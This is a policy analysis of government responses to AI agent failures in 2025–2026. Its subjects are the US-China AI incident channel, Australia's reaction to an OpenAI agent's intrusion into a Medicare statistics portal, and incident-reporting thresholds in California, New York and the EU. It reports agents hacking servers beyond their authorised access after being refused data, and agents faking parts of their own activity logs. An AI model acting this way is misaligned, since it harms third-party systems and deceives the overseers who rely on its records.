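On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so the poll is weak evidence of how many people were thinking of rogue agents.

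The result improves the agent bills' prospects but does not guarantee that they will pass. Fifty-six senators are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and far from the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump. Lieu has gained influence since July, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November. He wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors could rewrite the exclusion for testing when they reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expected that if Congress acted on AI at all in its remaining weeks, it would restrict exports of AI chips.

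House members also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with more than two dozen members and Moran as one of its three chairs. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to contact people in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, work out what caused the failure, and advise Congress on how to respond. That could give legislators an account of the incident besides the company's own postmortem. However, a caucus is an informal group that can't subpoena documents, and some of its contacts will work for the companies involved.

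## Did agent failures lead governments to negotiate with each other?

While Congress argued over its agent bills, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Intrusions by OpenAI's agents probably strengthened the case for it. But the two governments had already decided in May to hold AI talks, two months before agents broke into Hugging Face, and the AI clauses in their September statements mention no company or intrusion. In Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, ministers responded mostly by planning new domestic laws.

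### Diplomacy before the failures

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did three years later. But few people were using agents in 2023, and the signatories, who were worried about future models, cited no actual incident.

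That month the US and Chinese governments also agreed to hold formal talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss mainly military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as they had treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted to manage specific risks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest.

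The two governments planned a second round that August, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but it apparently never happened. More than two years after Geneva, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) described that meeting as the last official AI dialogue. The Biden administration did reach one more understanding in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

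None of the main diplomatic texts from before July 2026 appears to mention an agent failure. Diplomats had little reason to mention one, since in the best-known failures, at Replit and PocketOS, individual businesses lost their data. Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start intergovernmental talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, so the plan for talks cannot have been a response to the later incident at Hugging Face.

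### An agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an online statistics portal. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created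 a small test file.

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the statistics the agent copied were aggregates with no personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The damage was therefore small, but the behaviour was in one respect more troubling than at Hugging Face, because this agent was doing ordinary research, not taking a hacking test, when it was refused and hacked a different agency's server.

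| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and records it. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later. |
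| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the intrusion. |

News of the intrusion took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for the first 53 days, then knew for another 30 before telling Australia. The last nine days were a delay within the Australian government. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of an Australian news report. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then.

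The email's wording may have slowed things down further. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server and offered supporting evidence, as an outside researcher would after finding a flaw. It disclosed that an OpenAI model had found and used the flaw, but it presented the incident as a bug in the agency's server. The agency's security chief then passed the email on to colleagues as "a potential vulnerability". A message that opened by admitting a break-in would probably have reached a minister sooner.

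### The hearing and the Australian response

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman stayed away. Kwon apologised, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company conceded that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026), and Infobae reports that Kwon said its response was not good enough.

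Kwon also described a fix. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this monitoring let OpenAI tell New South Wales within 48 hours that an agent had got into a research database at its crime statistics office. That is far faster than 30 days, but it doesn't show that agents had stopped breaking in. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

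The committee wanted more than OpenAI's own monitoring. Six days later its members, from both main parties, wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, recommending that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report what they find, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). They also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them. Kwon had said OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting.

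On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate, rapid review by government agencies. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that his government plans an AI safety regulator in response to the breach. According to Head Topics, the regulator would be able to test models and impose significant penalties, and companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from them.

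The review's third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents. Some headlines made this sound more settled than it is. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also kept the findings secret, so outsiders can't see what the review concluded about the cause.

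OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the intrusion, which Albanese called unacceptable but minor. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecution would also have been difficult, since Australian law generally punishes unauthorised access only when a person intends it and knows it is unauthorised. Officials are considering making it an offence to fail to prevent such harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, argued that nobody should be able to plead that they did not know "the computer was loaded".

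The intrusion wasn't the only reason for these plans. Parliament had set up the AI committee in August, before the public or the government knew about the Medicare intrusion, and in September a junior minister said the government wanted to introduce AI safety bills by the end of the year. By December, Information Age expected legislation in 2027 and described the breach as "more fuel". Albanese complained directly to Altman, and there is no public sign that he sought an agreement with the US government.

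### The September agreement

US officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security during talks with Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington in late September. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the alert system a priority.

The two governments announced on 25 and 26 September that they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements together, and they are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's foreign ministry said only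 that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

| | US wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Long-term aim | No drift towards "global governance", in a White House adviser's words | A central role for the United Nations |
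| Human control, November | People involved in any military decision; no autonomy in major military actions | AI always under human control |

The fourth row shows the most serious difference. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that, three days after the summit, a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the UN should lead it.

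### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Earlier in November, in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they were setting up a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

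On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. China's public summary didn't list the subjects Bessent had named.

Bessent's reference to each side's own models leaves unclear whether the channel covers attacks by third parties using those models. If a criminal gang in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might not consider that an incident involving its model, or even know that it had happened. US officials might consider it the kind of incident the channel is for.

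Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

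VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the commitment. In the Chinese account, as relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. That account does not mention the military, though Xi could have agreed to more in private.

Bessent's version is also ambiguous. His first phrase would require a person's involvement when a ship's defence system shoots down an incoming missile, because that is a military decision. His second phrase would require it only if shooting down one missile counts as a "major" action. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. By 28 November neither government had explained how the commitment would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to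 keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Trump was even vaguer, but went beyond military uses. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, quotes him promising "joint guardrails" and saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". It isn't clear whether the separate dialogue session due in November took place.

### Did the intrusions cause the channel?

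The best evidence that agent failures led governments to negotiate is the order of events. Reports of the May agreement describe talks on AI governance in general. The incident channel seems to have been added to the public plans only in September, after two months of disclosures about OpenAI and Anthropic. Bessent said the talks could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable agents. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* concluded that the rogue-agent stories had reached the presidents' agenda.

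That last inference goes a little too far. The article's source, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that US officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks, which can include deliberate attacks by people using AI. Bessent later complained that attacks were coming from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. He may have wanted a channel to confront China about those attacks at least as much as one to report American accidents.

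Analysts drew on the intrusions more directly than the governments did. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, said Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the US regulates its most advanced models enough. The intrusions would have been good grounds for that concern, but Singer's remark doesn't establish that they caused it.

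Trade probably mattered more to the dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry announced it as a result of economic talks from 20 to 23 September, and put it under the existing trade consultations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* adds that they had already held the first session. The National Security Council and the State Department had led the US side in Geneva. The AI items were part of an eight-point package that also included an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The governments had also extended their trade truce by two months.

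Both leaders also wanted something to show for the visit, which otherwise brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The AI safety channel was easy to announce because it had no defined obligations. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so the channel fitted a wider effort to avoid misunderstandings.

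The talks would very likely have gone ahead without the intrusions. It is harder to say whether the channel would have been drafted without them. The intrusions probably helped, because they were a real example of an AI accident crossing borders, which had previously been only a prediction. But only the negotiators' own records could show whether they discussed OpenAI when they drafted the channel.

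### A channel is not a treaty

The 2026 announcements are closer to the Cold War hotline than to a binding agreement. A hotline lets one government warn another, while a binding agreement would limit what governments or their companies may do and would usually need some way to check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union had both. They set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they signed an agreement that obliged each to notify the other of accidents that risked a nuclear detonation.

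A government can share through a channel only what it knows. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Chinese investigators might have traced a break-in to an American company in June, and for the next 53 days neither that company nor the US government could have explained it. Even then, without a federal reporting duty, a warning might have depended on whether OpenAI chose to give one. The domestic bills on incident reporting would therefore do more to make the channel useful than another summit would.

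The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. A warning that a company's agent had escaped from a test, and that the company had fixed the problem, would be a bug explanation, and a state that had ordered the attack could send the same one. METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave them access to its transcripts. The American and Chinese governments seem unlikely to give each other that kind of access soon.

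Most of the analysts quoted on the talks expected little from them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" and thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge doubted they would solve any major problem and hoped the two sides would agree on basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

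Even modest results could be useful. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the US and Chinese governments need to talk regularly before an emergency, and officials who already know each other are more likely to believe a warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the tariff truce.

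## Could small agent failures have led to regulation under any description?

The United States and China have not said publicly what counts as an AI incident for their new channel. Laws in California, New York and Europe do define one, but their definitions exclude most of the agent failures of 2025 and 2026. No AI safety law would have required a report when an agent wiped PocketOS's database in April 2026, whether the companies called the failure a bug, a user's mistake or a rogue machine. Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualified as a reportable incident.

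### Where the law sets the line

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models, meaning those that take more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

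- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
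- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. Legislators chose this limit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they amended the bill to restrict some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

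The damage from coding agents has been nowhere near $1 billion. If each wiped database cost its owner $200,000 (an invented figure), it would take 5,000 deletions to reach that amount. Even then, 5,000 separate deletions in a year would not meet SB 53's threshold, because the law counts only the damage from a single incident. News coverage could give a different impression. Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, listed autonomous cyberattacks among the incidents that companies must report, but SB 53 mentions such attacks only as a cause of catastrophic harm.

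New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but it also covered some incidents that showed an increased risk of such harm, including a model acting without a user's request. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's. RAISE now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

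The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss for a serious incident. Its definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and "serious harm to property or the environment". Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies that signed the Act's voluntary code of practice must do so within fixed deadlines, which according to BCLP are two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must also provide a root cause analysis, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A company would therefore have to give its bug explanation to a regulator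 that could ask follow-up questions.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold much like California's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An independent evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge. Because the threshold covers what a model might do, the evaluator could report a danger before the harm occurred.

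The table applies these rules to the two incidents, ignoring whether each rule was in force at the time. The last row is ordinary data protection law.

| Rule | Deletion at PocketOS | Intrusion at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No report due | Arguable under the deception category; a state official said no |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No report due | Same doubt, with a 72-hour deadline |
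| EU AI Act | Very unlikely, since Railway restored the data | Disputed; OpenAI told the AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Very unlikely, since the agent used a valid key | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | Only if an evaluator found a risk of mass harm, and the draft concerns releases, not internal tests |
| EU and UK data protection law | Possibly, if it applied to the rental firms | Yes, if the agents reached personal data |

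Only the last row could realistically cover a deletion like PocketOS's. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* quotes the definition of a personal data breach, which includes "accidental or unlawful destruction" of data. A European rental firm that lost its customers' bookings to someone else's agent might have had to tell its data protection regulator within 72 hours. But that duty falls on the business that held the data, and the regulator would check how well that business had protected its customers. The makers of the model and the coding tool would not have to report under this rule unless they also handled the data.

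### The Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI analyzed the intrusion in July. They ruled out the three categories that require harm, then considered the deception category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions, though perhaps they only used every means available. The test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion for tests arguably didn't apply. A materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to show, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They concluded that a report was arguably not required.

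At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Technical reports that appeared 16 days later showed that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception much easier to prove but leaves open the question of catastrophic risk.

European commentators also disagree. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this one was. A break-in that takes a few datasets is plainly a cybersecurity breach under the code, but it is reportable under the Act itself only if it amounts to serious harm to property or another listed harm.

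A company's description of a failure can affect whether the failure must be reported under SB 53's deception category, although it would have made no difference at PocketOS. The developer is the first to decide whether its model "used deceptive techniques". If it blames a misconfigured network instead, it has nothing to report, and the state may never learn enough to disagree. Arnold and Llerena similarly complain that a developer may need the results of an investigation to know whether it must file the report that would start the investigation.

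From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year about the incidents it has reviewed, which may show how often developers report. The individual reports are exempt from public records law. By the same date the state must begin reviewing how SB 53 defines the models and companies it applies to, but the review leaves out the definition of an incident.

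### Would a lower threshold have caught the small failures?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. It would have required reports of a model acting on its own if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Wiener may well be right about Hugging Face, but the bill probably would not have required a report of a coding agent deleting a small company's bookings.

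OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" while models are in training or evaluation. This monitoring would catch another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but not a failure like the one at PocketOS, whose agent was a customer's tool in ordinary use with a working key. OpenAI's top executives had opposed SB 1047, so their change of position also counts against the idea that companies used their explanations of the intrusion only to avoid new rules.

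Some laws can be enforced without an incident. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, though no incident was involved. OpenAI replied that the group had misread wording that the company called "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

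California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. He wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards. Bonta also dismissed talk of rogue machines. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" and one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

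The repairs did not stop Bonta from suing. The same unfair-practices law was available to him in April, when PocketOS lost its data, and it does not require 50 injuries. A high incident threshold therefore can't fully explain why officials didn't act on the small failures.

### How a problem gets onto the agenda

Before legislators lower a threshold or write a new law, they have to decide that the problem deserves their time. John Kingdon studied that decision in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He described three streams that run fairly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often because of statistics or a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise solutions, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The politics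 stream includes elections, the public mood and changes of administration. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs try to get their solution adopted.

The PocketOS incident in April 2026 gave the problem stream a vivid story but no statistics on how often agents destroy data. No bill on agents was ready, and the White House opposed new rules. The intrusion three months later was an alarming problem, and by then several drafts were already circulating and an election was approaching. The AI Kill Switch Act is close to a textbook case of a solution waiting for a problem, because its draft was finished before its sponsors could have heard of the intrusion.

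Thomas Birkland looked more closely at sudden events in *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so industry and officials have little chance to settle the matter quietly first.

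PocketOS fits most of that definition. It falls short mainly because a reader could easily miss the prospect of worse harm in a story about car rental bookings. The Hugging Face intrusion suggested worse harm immediately, because the next target might be a hospital or a power company. In September the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called it "a warning shot" and said much of the country's digital infrastructure was at risk, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). For now, they asked the companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development, because the lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

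Birkland also found that events have more effect when organised groups are ready to use them. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Much of the public blamed the captain, who had been drinking. The "human factor" explanation for a deleted television season similarly blames one person's conduct. But environmental groups were organised, and Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability since the 1970s. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised liability limits and required double hulls for new tankers. Blaming the captain was convenient for the industry, but it did not prevent regulation once the other conditions were in place.

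### Six episodes compared

The table compares six episodes from earlier in the period. In each one, a company announced some kind of repair, so the table describes what was repaired.

| Episode | Fix offered | Victim | Harm to outsiders | Government systems touched | Loss | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate databases | A customer | None known | No | Data recovered | None known |
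| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Old instructions removed | Jewish people, a named X user, politicians | Yes | No | Not financial | Letters, a meeting; Turkey blocked posts |
| Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025–26 | Image editing restricted | Women and children | Yes | No | Not financial, but grave for victims | Investigations, temporary blocks, EU ban |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Delayed deletion | A software firm | Yes, rental firms and drivers | No | Days of disruption; data recovered | None known |
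| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Real-time monitoring | An Australian agency | Yes | Yes | No patient records known taken | Inquiry; regulator planned |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation, monitoring, training | An AI platform | Yes | No | Some datasets and credentials | Bills, investigations, lawsuits |

The companies offered to fix the fault every time, so the offer cannot explain why governments responded to some episodes and ignored others. The quality or timing of the fix might still matter, but OpenAI published by far the most thorough account, about the Hugging Face episode, and faced the strongest government response.

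The size of the loss doesn't explain which failures drew an official response either. The Medicare agent copied aggregate statistics and left a small test file, yet Australia is now planning a regulator. Harm to outsiders explains more, since Replit's failure seems to have hurt only its customer. But the PocketOS failure harmed rental firms that had never chosen the agent, and no official is known to have acted. Contact with a government system clearly helped prompt the response in Australia, but it played no part in the response to Grok's images.

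The six cases also divide cleanly by whether the AI system did something that is usually a crime when a person does it knowingly. It did at Hugging Face, in the Medicare portal and with the sexualised images. Deleting a customer's database with a valid key generally isn't a crime, and most of Grok's offensive posts were legal in the United States. The exception also fits, since the country that blocked Grok's posts was Turkey, where insulting the president is an offence. This would make sense as a cause, because there were already laws, police units and victims' groups for hacking and intimate images. Officials could start from an offence they recognised and ask who should answer for it.

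Six cases cannot establish this, though. A yes-or-no factor that is unrelated to the outcome, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, will match the outcome in all six by luck one time in 64. A researcher who tries ten such factors has about a 15% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The factor here came from looking at the cases, and the people who chose the cases already knew how they turned out. Famous episodes are also more likely to have had an official response. The factors overlap, since most victims of a hack are outsiders. The politics of AI also changed a great deal between July 2025 and July 2026.

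### CrowdStrike, a bug that nobody disputed

A much larger failure, which involved no AI agent, provides a harder test. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update called for 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not restart to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

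Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in technology outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. That exceeds the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but much of it was lost income, which may not count as property damage.

CrowdStrike published a technical account of the fault, and nobody seriously disputed that it was a bug. In September 2024 one of its senior executives, Adam Meyers, apologised to a House subcommittee. The Transportation Department's investigation concerned how Delta Air Lines had treated its stranded passengers. Delta claimed losses of about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of its claims go forward. No federal law changing software companies' liability is known to have followed.

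Losses of $5.4 billion and thousands of stranded passengers didn't lead to a new law, so it is unsurprising that the weekend PocketOS lost didn't either. On this reading, lawmakers didn't act on deleted databases because they usually don't act when business software fails.

Legislators could also have seen no reason to go further because CrowdStrike explained the bug so completely. That is less likely because the push for software liability had stalled before the outage. The Biden administration proposed moving more liability onto software makers in March 2023, and Congress had passed nothing when the outage happened 16 months later. The case is still only weak evidence about AI agents. Agents choose their own commands, unlike a security update sent to millions of machines, and Congress might see agents as a newer kind of danger.

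### Other reasons for the inaction

The simplest alternative explanation for the lack of regulation is that the harm was small and recoverable. Lemkin recovered his database, and Railway restored PocketOS's. Legislators have limited time and could reasonably decide that a customer with working backups didn't need a new law. This fits the deletions well, but the Medicare case shows that a tiny loss can prompt plans for a law if it reveals something more worrying. Since harm was low in both kinds of case, the difference must have been in their wider implications, and calling a failure a bug is partly an attempt to persuade people that it has none.

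The customers had also agreed to use the products. A business that connects an agent to its database accepts some of the risk, and US law has long left such losses to be settled by contract. This argument is weakest for the rental firms that used PocketOS, because they had no say over its coding tool. No legislator is known to have taken up their case.

The third rival explanation is that the federal government did not want AI rules of any kind. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Later that month, days after Lemkin's posts about Replit, the administration published an AI Action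 Plan that sought to cut regulation and steer some federal funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. In September Senator Ted Cruz promised to try again to block state AI laws, calling a patchwork of standards "cataclysmic", according to Jacobs. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Brookings described the federal debate as stalled over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government.

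That administration would very probably have taken no action over PocketOS even if Railway had said nothing. Its reluctance to regulate is the best single explanation of federal inaction before July 2026, but it explains less about the states. California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025 despite pressure from Washington, and several states passed chatbot laws. These states were willing and able to regulate AI, but they focused on catastrophes and protecting children.

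### The case that the explanations mattered

Bug explanations may have had effects that officials would not have recorded. They ended news stories quickly. Replit's repairs and promised refund soon satisfied Lemkin, whereas a victim with an unanswered complaint might have gone to a regulator or a legislator. Kingdon's account suggests that a problem fades from attention when nobody keeps raising it. In a few places officials did relent after a promise of repairs, as when Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines unblocked Grok.

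One objection is that the deletion stories ended mainly because the victims got their data back. But Crane's complaint went unanswered for more than a day and still led to no hearing, and little of the early coverage mentioned Railway's repair.

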